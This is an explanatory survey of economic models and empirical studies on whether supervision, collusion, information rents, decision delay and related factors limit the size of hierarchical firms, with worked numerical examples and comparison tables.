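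Sending two supervisors every time is expensive. Kofman and Lawarrée found that a larger penalty can make up for sending the second only sometimes, provided the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor who is first and who is second, and keeps the worker from knowing whether that has happened. A second supervisor who knows that the first has already lied can collect a reward for exposing the lie, and so demands a larger bribe than the worker can profitably pay. The larger penalty is not enough if the principal always or never tells the supervisors their order.

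### When collusion limits the size of a firm

Datta's paper includes an example in which collusion does limit a firm's size. Supervisors' pay again depends on audits of the workers below them, and the risk that audit reports from successive tiers will conflict deters collusion. Mookherjee explains that conflicts become less likely as the firm grows, which makes a false report safer.

Suppose that managers at every tier will take bribes, so only the owner's own checks reliably expose a lie. The owner can check one worker per period. With 25 workers, a false report about any one of them has a 1 in 25 chance of exposure, so a supervisor who could take a bribe of 2 must have at least 50 to lose to stay honest. With 125 workers, the supervisor must have at least 250 to lose, and with 625 workers, 1,250. Each worker's output stays the same, so eventually the firm cannot afford to keep its supervisors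 honest. The original proof avoided this problem because every manager could provide reliable checks, so the number of reliable checks grew with the firm.

In Tsumagari's model, the firm grows by adding foremen rather than tiers. Each foreman's report is still compared with those of the same two neighbours when the firm has a thousand foremen, so lying does not become safer. In Datta's example, collusion limits the firm's size because reliable checks become scarcer as the firm adds tiers. Mookherjee calls Datta's case a sketch, and in 2009 concluded that economists still had no workable general model in which collusion determines a firm's size.

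### Hiding what a bribe would cost

A bribe is easier to arrange when the person offering it knows what the inspector will accept. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, proposed that the principal randomize inspectors' pay and keep each inspector's pay secret from the people being inspected. A highly paid inspector has more to lose and will refuse a bribe that a low-paid colleague would accept.

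Suppose an offender gains 10 from a crime and loses 20 if the inspector reports it. The principal detects a false report a quarter of the time and then fires the inspector. If every inspector earns an efficiency wage of 40, lying costs an inspector 0.25 × 40 = 10 on average. The offender would therefore have to pay a bribe of at least 10, which leaves no profit from the crime.

The principal can achieve the same result by paying a premium of 40 to half the inspectors, chosen at random, and none to the rest. An offender who offers a tiny bribe succeeds half the time and breaks even on average (10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0). One who offers slightly more than 10 can bribe every inspector but makes a small loss. Neither bribe makes the crime profitable, and the average premium falls from 40 to 20. Ortner and Chassang's best scheme, which also uses intermediate wages, reduces it to about 12.3.

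New York City's Operation Ampscam worked similarly. Police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them into approving poor work. Contractors could not tell which inspectors were undercover officers, so they had reason to be careful about offering bribes even to corruptible inspectors.

These savings depend on keeping each inspector's wage secret, because inspectors who could prove their wage could negotiate a bribe as before. The calculation also assumes that inspectors differ only in their wages, but some are also more reluctant than others to take bribes. Ortner and Chassang show that random pay helps if slight reluctance is common and strong reluctance is rare. If stronger reluctance is more common, equal pay deters more crime for the same budget. Offenders are then already unsure what bribe an inspector will accept, and random pay gives them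 a chance of meeting one who will accept a small bribe.

A principal who tries random pay cannot judge it by the total number of reported crimes, because reports may fall either when there is less crime or when inspectors hide more of it. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing inspectors on different wages while offenders' behaviour is unchanged. The principal can use each group's reporting rate to calculate how many reports a different mix of wages would produce. If a mix with the same average wage would produce more reports, a small move toward it reduces crime.

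## Which later models bring back a limit on size despite random inspection?

In the Calvo–Wellisz model, managers' only job is to keep the people below them working. When Chen and Suen (2017) write out the firm's profit in *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies*, sales depend only on the number of production workers, and managers appear only in the wage bill. Qian instead let every manager's effort affect output directly. Losses can then build up from tier to tier much as Williamson had assumed, even though supervisors check at random and everyone works as hard as the firm asks.

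### Effort that multiplies along the chain

Mookherjee gives Qian's formula for a firm's revenue. For a firm with *M* production workers and *n* tiers below the owner, it is

revenue = P × M × e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

Here e₁ is the effort of the production workers, e₂ is the effort of their supervisors, and so on up to the managers who report to the owner. *P* is what one production worker brings in when everyone in the chain works at full effort. Checks and penalties work as in the simple version of the Calvo–Wellisz model, so the wage is again the span multiplied by the cost of the required effort.

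Suppose the firm requires 0.95 of full effort from everyone. With three tiers below the owner, each production worker brings in 0.95³, or 0.857, of the possible revenue. With ten tiers the figure is 0.599, and with thirty it is 0.215. In the Calvo–Wellisz model it would be 0.95 in all three cases. More checks would not recover the difference, because everyone already meets the firm's requirement, and the firm has decided that the last 5% of each person's effort costs too much.

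Qian also considered the case in which people can only work fully or not at all. The firm then has to get full effort from everyone, so every term in the product equals 1, and a firm with thirty tiers loses no more than a firm with three. This is the simple Calvo–Wellisz model, which has no limit on size. The losses appear only when effort can take any value and the wage needed to induce it rises without bound as a person approaches full effort, so no firm can afford full effort from anyone.

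### Why should a manager's effort count twice?

Mookherjee objects that Qian's formula assumes the loss it should explain. An idle manager checks less, so subordinates work less, and the product already includes their lower effort. But Qian also multiplies by the manager's own effort. Mookherjee sees no clear reason for this extra loss, and concludes that Qian's model does not really solve the puzzle that Calvo and Wellisz left. Managers may do other things besides supervising, he says, but the model does not describe them.

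The business historian Alfred Chandler, whom Mookherjee quotes at the start of the same survey, offers the best reply. Chandler wrote in 1962 that executives "coordinate, appraise and plan", and that many never personally supervise the workforce. They also allocate tasks and provide equipment and materials. A diligent worker may produce very little if a manager three levels up has ordered the wrong parts.

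Multiplication is right if a day's work is useful only when everyone in the chain has done their job, and if their failures are unrelated. Three people who each do their job on 95 percent of days will then all do it on 85.7 percent of days. But failures may coincide, and late parts do no further harm on a day when the factory has no orders to fill. A manager may also notice a superior's mistake and correct it before it reaches the shop floor. Chandler's description therefore gives good reason to think that managers' effort matters, but weaker reason to think that the losses multiply at every tier.

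### Does Qian's firm stop growing?

Published accounts of Qian's model disagree about its main implication. Mookherjee says the model limits firm size. Goubko and Mishin (2008), in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, say Qian proved that profit increases with size, so control loss cannot stop a firm from growing.

Part of the explanation is that Qian fixed the firm's size. Chen (2013), in *Management Quality, Firm Organization and International Trade*, points out that the capital and the ratio of capital to labour are both fixed in Qian's firm. Qian worked out the best hierarchy for a firm of that size, including the number of tiers. Chen cites a 2003 paper by Kieron Meagher and adds that a firm free to choose its capital would grow without limit.

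Mookherjee argues that because nobody makes a full effort, everyone's effort falls short by some fixed amount. This follows if the firm asks for the same effort from every tier. But Qian found that in the best hierarchy, effort rises toward the top, and top managers work even harder as the hierarchy expands. If the shortfall shrinks fast enough from one tier to the next, the combined loss levels off.

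Suppose, for example, that the span is five, that a production worker brings in 1 when everyone makes a full effort, and that effort *e* costs a person 0.005e/(1 − e). This cost is 0.095 at an effort of 0.95 and rises without bound as *e* approaches 1. One firm asks everybody for 0.95 and pays them each 5 × 0.095 = 0.475. Another asks production workers for 0.95 but halves the shortfall from full effort at each higher tier, so supervisors work at 0.975, the next tier at 0.9875, and so on.

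| Tiers below the owner | Same effort: revenue per production worker | Same effort: profit per production worker | Rising effort: revenue per production worker | Rising effort: profit per production worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.268 | 0.915 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.005 | 0.903 | 0.101 |
| 30 | 0.215 | −0.379 | 0.903 | 0.101 |

The firm that asks for the same effort everywhere makes its largest total profit with nine tiers below the owner, and loses money with eleven or more. The firm that asks for more effort from senior managers makes about 0.10 per production worker however tall it gets, so its total profit grows without limit. It can afford the extra effort because each tier has a fifth as many people as the one below and pays each of them about twice as much, so the tier's total pay is only about 0.4 times that of the one below.

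Mookherjee's conclusion therefore applies to a firm whose managers cannot exceed some level short of full effort, whereas Goubko and Mishin, like Chen, describe a firm that can always get closer to full effort by paying more. Their account fits Qian's own results better, but it requires senior managers to work at very nearly full effort. In the example, a manager at the top of ten tiers works at 0.9999 of full effort and earns 256, or about 540 times as much as a production worker. If nobody could do better than 0.99, each further tier would lose at least 1 percent of revenue, and the limit would return, since workers need some pay however little they produce. That limit might still be too large to matter. With a span of five, a firm with ten tiers below the owner can have 9.8 million production workers, and ten losses of 1 percent come to less than a tenth of revenue.

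The example also helps to explain Qian's findings about pay. An extra percentage point of effort from a production worker raises revenue by at most 0.01, whereas the same effort from a manager with 625 production workers below raises it by up to 6.25. The firm therefore requires more effort from senior people and pays them more. When a firm expands without better technology, production workers work less and earn less, top managers work harder and earn more, and pay becomes more skewed. Production workers' effort and pay probably fall because a taller hierarchy wastes more of each worker's effort, so the firm gains less by paying for it.

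Qian treats the number of tiers as a continuous quantity. Chen instead counts whole tiers, and found that pay rises while a firm grows without adding a tier, then falls for existing employees when a new tier lets each supervisor oversee fewer people.

### What decides whether losses level off

In *Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy*, Meagher (2003) let the firm choose its size and let the technology of management vary. This produced a new prediction, that better information technology leads to larger hierarchies, and Meagher found support for it in published histories of how the modern corporation emerged. Any limit on size would then depend on how easy it is to manage people.

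Goubko and Mishin look for the condition that determines whether a firm's size is limited. As in Qian's model, a worker's output depends on the worker's own effort multiplied by that of every manager above. But superiors observe their subordinates' effort exactly, so the firm can pay for the effort it wants without random inspection or efficiency wages. Some control loss still remains, because a manager's costs rise without bound as control approaches perfection.

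Whether a firm's size has a limit depends on how quickly the cost of a manager rises with the size of the manager's unit. Goubko and Mishin find that this cost is proportional to the unit's size raised to some power. If the power is above 1, profit peaks and then falls as the firm grows, but if it is below 1, there may be no limit. Their condition for a limit simplifies to λε > 1, where λ measures how fast a manager's workload grows with the unit and ε measures how steeply the manager's costs rise with workload.

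With a span of five, each tier has a fifth as many managers as the tier below, and each manager runs a unit five times as large. If a manager's cost rises with unit size to the power of 0.4, each manager costs 1.9 times as much as one a tier down, so the whole tier costs 0.38 times as much as the tier below. If the power is 1.2, each manager costs 6.9 times as much, and the whole tier costs 1.38 times as much. In that case, managers also put less effort into control as their units get larger, which is the opposite of what Qian found.

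Goubko and Mishin say that reasonable values of λ and ε can give either result, but their evidence favours unlimited growth. They cite research in which managers' pay rises with the size of their unit raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.4, so a manager with a unit ten times as large earns only 1.6 to 2.5 times as much. If pay reflects the burden of the job, as their model assumes, such firms are well below the threshold at which control loss would stop them from growing.

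### Slow decisions and garbled orders

Random inspection addresses shirking, but it does less to shorten the time a hierarchy needs to reach a decision. In Keren and Levhari's model in *The Internal Organization of the Firm and the Shape of Average Costs* (1983), output falls as administrators spend longer on coordination. They worked out the cheapest hierarchy for each number of production workers and found that, under "reasonable, though not all, conditions", the average cost of output must eventually rise, even if production itself becomes more efficient on a larger scale.

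Delay may or may not limit a firm's size, depending on how much larger-scale production raises output per worker. Suppose a firm needs another tier each time its workforce grows fivefold, and the delay from each tier reduces output by 2 percent. If producing at five times the scale raises output per worker by 1 percent, growth makes the firm less efficient, but if the increase is 3 percent, the firm gains from every new tier despite the delay.

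Delay also changes the best shape for a hierarchy. In the Calvo–Wellisz model, spans widen toward the top. Keren and Levhari's earlier model, from *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), minimizes the sum of wages and the cost of slow decisions. Its spans generally widen toward the bottom, because most managers are there and wider spans save the most wages. As delay becomes more important relative to wages, the best spans become more equal.

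Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn have a more basic objection, that the models of Calvo and Wellisz and of Qian treat control as a matter of effort. People can work hard at the wrong thing. In the 1980s, one of them came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone whose foreign experts had no transport because the local government had not provided it. Two or three years later, the experts were still there, unable to do any useful work. Random checks of the project's accounts would probably have found nothing wrong.

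Their simulation follows only one superior and one subordinate, so it does not produce a best size for an organization. They argue that control will eventually collapse in any organization, including a group of equals who rely on a central office for information.

This result depends heavily on how much the superior learns independently. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's printed program, the superior gains only 0.003 in each round beyond what the subordinate sends in reply to requests, on a scale where 1 is perfect information. Their model can be simplified so that the quality of the superior's information goes from *I* in one round to 0.98 × I^1.2 + *r* in the next, up to a maximum of 1, where *r* is what the superior learns independently. If *r* is 0.003, quality falls from 1 to below one half in 13 rounds. If the superior's own visits to the shop floor raise *r* to 0.03, quality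 stays at 1, although a shock that pushed it below about 0.94 would still start a decline. They accept that cross-checks and other sources of information may postpone a collapse, but they did not simulate this.

They also cite Camacho and White's 1981 paper, *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, as a mathematical refutation of Calvo and Wellisz, but don't repeat its argument. Mookherjee's survey, written 28 years after that note, presents the proof as valid and describes its result as robust to many variations. The algebra is short enough to check by hand, so it is more promising to question the assumptions than the derivation.

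### The models compared

| Model | What superiors inspect | How output depends on managers | Is there a limit on size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson | Nothing | A fixed share of control disappears at each step down | Yes |
| Calvo and Wellisz, random inspection | Time worked, at unpredictable moments | Only through the effort of the people they supervise | No, if supervising is more profitable than working alone |
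| Calvo and Wellisz, announced supervision | Time worked, at moments employees know | Only through the effort of the people they supervise | Yes, if a supervisor watches one person at a time |
| Datta's example with collusion | The work of production workers | Through supervision, which bribes can undermine | Yes |
| Qian, effort zero or full | Effort, at random | Their effort multiplies output, but always equals 1 | No |
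| Qian, any level of effort | Effort, at random | Their effort multiplies output and is always below 1 | Yes, if effort has a ceiling below 1; otherwise the firm may grow without limit |
| Keren and Levhari | Nothing | Time spent on coordination reduces output | Yes, under many conditions but not all |
| Meagher | Effort, as in Qian's model | As in Qian's model, but management technology can improve | The firm chooses its size, and better information technology makes it larger |
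| Goubko and Mishin | Effort, always and perfectly | Their effort multiplies output | Yes, if a manager's cost grows faster than the unit; otherwise there may be none |
| Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn | Nothing, but subordinates send honest reports | Poor information leads to poor orders | No particular size, but control eventually collapses |

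## What else could limit hierarchies if control loss does not?

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) no longer attributed the limits on firm size to control loss. His 1967 model assumed that every report travels to the top of the firm and every order travels back down. He now pointed out that a large firm could instead buy a hundred small firms, leave each to run itself as before, and step in only where joint action brings a gain, which he called selective intervention. Such a firm would never do worse than the hundred separate firms and would sometimes do better. The same reasoning would favour buying another hundred, and so on until one firm produced everything.

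Since that has not happened, something must make selective intervention fail. Economists have proposed several explanations that would hold even if every subordinate put in full effort, but most of them do not easily explain why selective intervention would fail.

### Promises that owners and managers cannot rely on

Williamson begins his own answer with a small supplier run by its owner. A customer buys the supplier, keeps the former owner on to manage it as a division, and promises the manager all of the division's profit, so that the reward for hard work stays as strong as before.

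The manager no longer owns the machines, and so gains by running them hard and putting off maintenance. An owner would pay 10 for a repair this year to prevent 30 of damage next year, but a manager who keeps this year's profit and expects to move on would not. The new owner controls the accounts. If the division makes parts worth 100 at a cost of 80, the manager should receive 20, but the owner can cut this to 10 by lowering the internal price of the parts to 90. An independent supplier could refuse that price and use its machines for something else, but the manager cannot, because the machines now belong to the firm.

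A manager who expects this will not work hard for the promised profit. The firm therefore pays a salary, which removes the reason to wear out the machines but also some of the reason to work hard. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) reduced the problem to four promises. The manager promises to take care of the equipment. The owner promises to let the division keep its earnings, to intervene only when there is a net gain, and to share that gain honestly. None of these promises enforces itself. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, calls this a failure of commitment, since senior managers cannot credibly promise to leave their juniors alone. He adds that not all economists accept the argument.

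The main weakness of Williamson's argument is that many suppliers already have salaried managers who work for scattered shareholders. Buying one of these firms weakens incentives much less, and Williamson concedes that the puzzle then largely remains. He falls back on the costs of bureaucracy. Managers in a larger firm win promotion by getting along with other divisions, excuse each other's cost overruns, trade favours, and resist closing their own departments. These effects are plausible, but he does not measure them.

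Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called a related problem influence costs. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, summarize these as the costs of people trying to sway decisions for their own benefit, and of the rules organizations adopt to stop them. A manager can create such costs while working hard, for example by spending every Friday arguing for a bigger budget. But Rasmusen and Zenger object that neither the influence-cost argument nor Williamson's shows why the costs should rise with the size of the firm.

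A simple contest illustrates the objection. Suppose that managers compete for a promotion worth 100, and that each manager's chance of winning equals their share of the total lobbying. With two managers, each spends 25 on lobbying; with ten, each spends 9; and with a hundred, each spends 0.99. The total rises from 50 to 90 to 99 but never exceeds the value of the promotion, so spending per manager falls as the firm grows. Influence costs can limit the firm's size only if larger firms give each manager more to compete for.

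### Costs that only the worker knows

A worker who knows better than the owner what a job will cost can earn more than that cost, as the worker did on good days in Tirole's model of bribery. Economists call this surplus an information rent. The owner can reduce the rent by offering less, but then some worthwhile jobs do not get done. McAfee and McMillan (1995) found in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* that this loss grows with the number of tiers between the person who has the information and the person who makes the decision.

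Suppose a job is worth 100 to the owner and costs the worker anything from 0 to 100, with every cost equally likely. An owner who deals directly with the worker does best to offer 50. The worker accepts half the time, and the owner makes 25 on average.

If there is a manager between the owner and the worker, the owner pays the manager for a finished job, and the manager offers the worker a lower price and keeps the difference. The manager does best by offering the worker half of what the owner pays. The owner still does best by offering 50, so the manager offers the worker 25, and the worker does the job only a quarter of the time. The owner's average profit falls to 12.5. A second manager would cut it to 6.25, and each further tier would halve it again, even though nobody shirks.

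The loss depends on limited liability. If the manager could pay the owner 25 in advance for the right to receive the full 100, the manager would offer the worker 50 and break even, and the owner would again make 25. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, lists three conditions under which delegation costs the owner nothing:

- The owner can observe either what the manager pays the subordinate or how they divide the work.
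- The owner and manager agree on terms before the manager deals with the subordinate.
- The manager does not mind risk and has no limit on liability.

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) showed in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* that suitable monitoring and the right order of contracting can eliminate the problem. Later work extended the result to any number of tiers. Mookherjee thinks these conditions fit a large contractor with money in reserve better than a salaried manager.

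This theory also applies to a chain of independent subcontractors, each of whom would take a cut in the same way. It therefore gives a reason to avoid long chains but doesn't explain why a firm should buy from another firm instead of owning it.

### The time it takes to read reports

Even when people work as hard as they can, there is a limit to how fast they can read. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treated managers as information processors with limited capacity and judged a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

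Suppose that 4,096 shops each send in a sales report and that reading a report takes one hour. One person would need 4,096 hours, or about two working years. In a tree, each manager reads *s* reports and passes one summary up. Managers in the same tier read at the same time, so each tier adds *s* hours. With *n* reports, the total is

time = s × (ln n / ln s)

where the fraction is the number of tiers of managers.

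| Reports each manager reads | Tiers of managers | Managers | Hours until the top has the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 64 | 2 | 65 | 128 |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 48 |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,095 | 24 |

Adding managers saves time, but with diminishing returns, and below a span of about three the extra tiers add more time than they save. Delay also grows slowly with size. With a span of four, the firm would get its total in 48 hours with 16.8 million shops, only twice as long as with 4,096.

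In this tree, senior managers sit idle until the first summaries arrive. Radner proposed a faster hierarchy in which managers at every level start reading at once. For example, 512 managers could each read eight reports. Half of them would then pass their totals to the other half, and so on until one total remained. This takes 8 + 9 = 17 hours, compared with 32 for the 585 managers in the table.

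Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) also considered how quickly new tasks arrive. With a span of four, the lowest managers finish a batch of reports in four hours and can then start the next, even though the firm needs 24 hours to produce each total.

Economists disagree about whether delay limits the size of a firm. John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom argued in the 1980s that it does, because a hierarchy has to work with deadlines and delays. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* also finds a limit, since the top office of a large enough hierarchy costs more to run than its information is worth. Hierarchies should be smaller where conditions change faster. But *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* shows that delay need not make large firms less efficient, because a firm can choose how much information to use.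 A shop in a large chain can set its prices from yesterday's local sales, just as an independent shop would.

Williamson had made much the same reply to Geanakoplos and Milgrom. A head office that leaves a shop alone does not slow it down. Delay therefore limits how much a head office can usefully coordinate. It limits how much one owner can own only if head offices cannot stop themselves from interfering.

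### Scarce talent at the top

In Robert Lucas's 1978 model, as Holmstrom and Tirole describe it, one manager runs each firm, and the problem is to make the best use of scarce managerial talent. Suppose a manager with talent *x* and *n* workers produces x√n, and each worker costs 1. The best number of workers is then x²/4, so a manager with a talent of 20 should employ 100 people and one with 40 should employ 400. Sherwin Rosen extended the idea to several tiers in 1982. A good decision at the top makes everyone below more productive, so the ablest people should run the largest organizations, but they have limited attention to divide among their subordinates.

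The limit in this example comes from the square root, which makes each extra worker add less than the last. One owner could still employ both managers and leave each to run a separate business. Rasmusen and Zenger ask why a firm must have only one chief executive when it could hire a team. They answer that a team is hard to reward well when nobody can tell who contributed what, and that this gets harder as the team grows.

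In their model, the firm sees only the team's total output, which depends partly on luck, and punishes everyone if the total falls below some threshold. Suppose luck typically moves each worker's output up or down by 5, independently of the others, and shirking lowers a worker's output by 10. The firm sets the threshold so that a team with one shirker misses it half the time. If nobody shirks, the chance of missing it is 2 percent for a single worker, 16 percent for a team of four, 31 percent for a team of 16, and 42 percent for a team of 100. In a large team, punishment depends almost entirely on luck, and workers want higher pay to accept the risk.

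Small firms can therefore reward results more cheaply and attract more talented people. Large firms could pay each department for its own output, but Rasmusen and Zenger argue that a department's output usually depends on the work of other departments. The theory explains why large firms pay differently, but it doesn't rule out large firms, since a firm that cannot use team bonuses can pay fixed wages and watch people work.

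### When one mistake spoils the product

Kremer's (1993) O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, describes production in which a mistake at any stage can ruin the whole product. *The O-ring theory of the firm* (Rauh, 2018) combines this with the benefits of dividing up the work. When more workers share the tasks equally, each has fewer to learn and makes fewer mistakes, but more people can make one.

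In Rauh's main example, each worker avoids mistakes with probability (1/(nD))^(1/n), where *D* is a constant. The chance that all *n* workers do so is therefore 1/(nD). If *D* is 3, a worker alone succeeds 33 percent of the time. Each of ten workers succeeds 71 percent of the time, but all ten succeed only 3.3 percent of the time. With a hundred workers, the figures are 94 percent and 0.33 percent.

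Whether this limits the firm depends on how much people gain from specializing. In Rauh's model, output when nobody makes a mistake is proportional to n^(1+γ), where γ measures how much learning a task improves the work. If γ is 0.5, a hundred workers produce 1,000 times as much as one worker when all goes well, but they succeed a hundredth as often. Their average output is therefore ten times as large, so hiring them all is unlikely to be profitable. If γ is 1.5, their average output is 1,000 times as large, and growth is profitable despite the failures.

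Even where mistakes do set a limit, it is on the number of people who work on one product rather than on the size of the firm. A firm can add a second production line, and a fault on one line need not affect the other.

### What random inspection could relieve

Random inspection deters people from doing things they know are wrong and that a check would reveal. It helps most with the team problem, because it lets the firm judge individuals instead of the team's total output. Rasmusen and Zenger expect large firms to rely more on monitoring for this reason. Rauh likewise finds that shirking alone can limit the firm's size only when the firm sees nothing but the team's output. If it can see each worker's output, the firm may even grow larger than is efficient.

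Random supervision could also reduce the rents that managers take. *Delegated Contracting (2025)* studies principals who cannot communicate with the agent directly and rely on a delegate to choose which permitted contract to offer. In the earlier example, requiring the manager to offer the worker at least 50 would restore the owner's profit to 25, and random checks of what workers received could enforce this requirement. Random checks of machines could discourage managers from skipping maintenance, though an owner-managed supplier would not need such checks.

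Checks from above cannot make an owner keep promises to a division. An outside auditor might catch a false depreciation charge but would find it much harder to judge whether an intervention was worthwhile. Checks would also do little about influence costs, since they can expose invented figures but not a one-sided argument built on true ones. They cannot create managerial talent, although they may free some of a talented manager's time.

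Random sampling can sometimes replace a slow chain of reports. Without any managers, the owner of the 4,096 shops could read 24 randomly chosen reports in 24 hours. Their average would typically differ from the average for all shops by about a fifth of the usual variation between shops, which may be accurate enough for planning. But each shop would have only a 0.6 percent chance of being sampled, so the owner would probably miss a shop that was about to fail.

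Honest mistakes are similar. If a product goes through 100 stages and each has a 1 percent chance of ruining it, 37 percent of products come out intact. Random checks that find and repair a fifth of the mistakes raise that share to only 45 percent. The same checks could achieve far more if the mistakes came from carelessness, because people would then take more care even at the stages that nobody checked.

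## Do companies with more tiers lose more control?

Researchers can answer this question from company data only if firms differ in their number of tiers for reasons unrelated to size or success, and if control is measured separately from profit. Suppose each new tier reduces a firm's output by 3 percent through lost control, but firms add a tier only where it raises output by 5 percent in other ways. Firms with more tiers will then look more efficient, even though each tier reduces control. If firms instead add tiers after something has gone wrong, the tiers will appear to have caused the trouble.

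Some differences between firms affect both the number of tiers and the loss of control. A *Strategic Management Journal* study, summarized in ESM's *New Big-Data Study Finds Correlation Between Strong Cultures, Fewer Managers*, found that companies with stronger and more widely shared cultures tend to have fewer managers per employee. People who already share the owner's aims probably need less supervision and shirk less. Anyone comparing such a firm with one that has more tiers could easily mistake the effect of culture on control for an effect of the tiers.

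### Bureaucratic costs in large manufacturers

In 1975, Williamson argued that large firms suffer from alienated employees, managers who lose touch with reality, weak incentives and distorted communication. Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, looked for these bureaucratic costs in 1998 data on 784 US manufacturers with sales above $500 million. Overall, the results supported Williamson. Bureaucratic costs rose with size and were associated with slower growth and lower profits, while economies of scale raised profits.

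The result for distorted communication, the factor closest to control loss, was inconclusive. Chance alone would produce a result at least as strong about one time in five. Canbäck measured distorted communication by the number of tiers, using organization charts and other records for 386 of the firms. The study therefore tests whether firms with more tiers perform worse, and assumes that their messages are more distorted.

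Firms with more tiers were slightly less profitable and grew slightly faster. An increase of one standard deviation in tiers (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a 0.16 standard deviation decrease in profitability. But the standard error implies a range from about −0.48 to +0.17, so the true effect could be a substantial decrease or a small increase. The growth figures cover the five years up to 1998, so some firms may have had more tiers because they had grown quickly.

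Canbäck's other measures are also indirect. The measure of weak incentives is research spending as a share of sales, and higher spending went with lower profits. Part of that link may be arithmetic, because accountants deduct research spending from profit immediately. The strongest link was between slow growth and out-of-touch management, which Canbäck inferred from the age of the company and how long its senior officers had worked there. Old companies may grow slowly for other reasons, such as selling to markets that have stopped growing.

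In a longer working paper, *Diseconomies of Scale in Large Corporations* (2004), Canbäck calls the claim that bureaucratic costs rise with size "tautological". The claim that tiers increase with size is nearly tautological too, since a firm with more people usually needs more tiers. The study also compares different firms at one date, so it cannot show what happens to control when a particular firm adds a tier.

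### Flat and tall American companies

*The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) followed about 300 large US firms from 1986 to 1998. Chief executives gained direct subordinates, and the number of tiers between them and division heads fell. The data cover only the top of each hierarchy and don't measure how well anyone carried out instructions.

Guadalupe and Wulf, in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, traced some of this flattening to trade liberalization. Firms that it exposed to more competition removed positions between the chief executive and division managers. Because the cause came from outside the firms, this is closer to the variation a test needs, but competition can also make people work harder because they fear for their jobs. The firms also raised division managers' pay and tied more of it to results at the same time, so it would be hard to tell how much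 of any improvement in control came from having fewer tiers.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) has the largest set of data on whole hierarchies. It uses the online résumés of seven million employees to estimate the number of tiers in 3,128 US public firms between 2016 and 2023. It ranks jobs by how employees move between them. If many analysts become associates and few associates become analysts, associates rank higher. It then groups jobs whose ranks are too close to separate reliably and counts each group as a tier.

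The average firm had 9.5 tiers and the median firm had eight. Ewens and Giroud's data include firms with 45 tiers and firms with 1.6 million employees, although Canbäck had written that no US business had more than ten tiers or a million employees.

These tiers are not necessarily steps in a chain of command. The median firm had about 710 employees. If 710 people formed a pyramid with eight tiers, each supervisor would have only about 2.4 subordinates, whereas Gallup's median manager has five or six. With 5.5 subordinates per supervisor, they would need only about five tiers. At the investment bank Jefferies, most associates were in the eighth tier when Ewens and Giroud looked at the whole firm, but in the third when they looked only at bankers. An instruction to an analyst does not have to pass through every job ranked between analyst and associate.

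Ewens and Giroud compared firms in the same year and industry with similar total assets. Their estimates imply the following differences between a firm and another with twice as many tiers:

| Outcome | Difference in the taller firm | Average for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, as a share of assets | +1.6 percentage points | −2% |
| Overhead costs, as a share of assets | +5.6 percentage points | 31% |
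| Wages, as a share of assets | +1.0 percentage point | 8% |
| Revenue per employee | −$119,000 | $586,000 |

Taller firms spend more on administration but earn higher operating profits even after that expense. Their lower revenue per employee could result from control loss, but it would also occur if everyone worked equally hard and taller firms had more managers. Firms that use more labour for the same assets would also tend to have both more tiers and less revenue per person. Ewens and Giroud report similar results when they compare firms with similar numbers of employees, which makes the explanation based on labour use less likely.

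Ewens and Giroud describe their findings as correlations. Only 18 percent of firms changed their number of tiers during the period, so the results mostly compare different firms rather than the same firm before and after a change. They found that pharmaceutical companies had about 4 percent more tiers, relative to other firms, after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Firms that advertised more jobs involving AI reduced their tiers by about 6 percent for each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of such jobs, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Both results concern why firms change their number of tiers and don't show how the change affects control.

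### What happens when a firm adds a tier

Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, followed individual French manufacturers from year to year between 2002 and 2007. Their data covered more than 70,000 firms a year, which produced about 90 percent of the sector's value added. They divided employees into four tiers by occupation, with clerks and manual workers at the bottom, then supervisors, senior staff, and paid owners and directors. A firm gained a tier when it first employed someone in another of these groups.

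After allowing for general trends, firms that added a tier increased their value added by 4.0 percent and their total hours worked by 5.5 percent, while average pay in their existing tiers fell by 12.2 percent. Firms that dropped a tier shrank, and average pay in the remaining tiers rose by the same amount. Firms that grew without adding a tier raised pay throughout.

Chen's model of supervision predicts this pattern, because narrower spans make checks more frequent. But Caliendo and colleagues found that firms reduced average pay by changing who worked in each tier, particularly by hiring less experienced people, rather than by cutting individual employees' wages. They prefer a theory in which managers solve problems that workers cannot. When a firm adds a manager to handle the rarest problems, the people below can know less. Their evidence fits this theory better, although employers may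 also find it easier to pay new recruits less for the same job than to cut the pay of existing staff.

Value added per hour fell by about 1.5 percent in firms that added a tier. Control loss could explain this, but so could firms charging less to sell more. Caliendo, Mion and colleagues (2020), in *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms*, separated these effects using data on the quantities that firms produced. In firms that added a tier because of an outside change in demand or productivity, the extra tier raised productivity by about 6 percent when output was measured in physical quantities, but lowered it by about 3 percent when output was measured in revenue. These figures imply that prices fell by about 8.5 percent.

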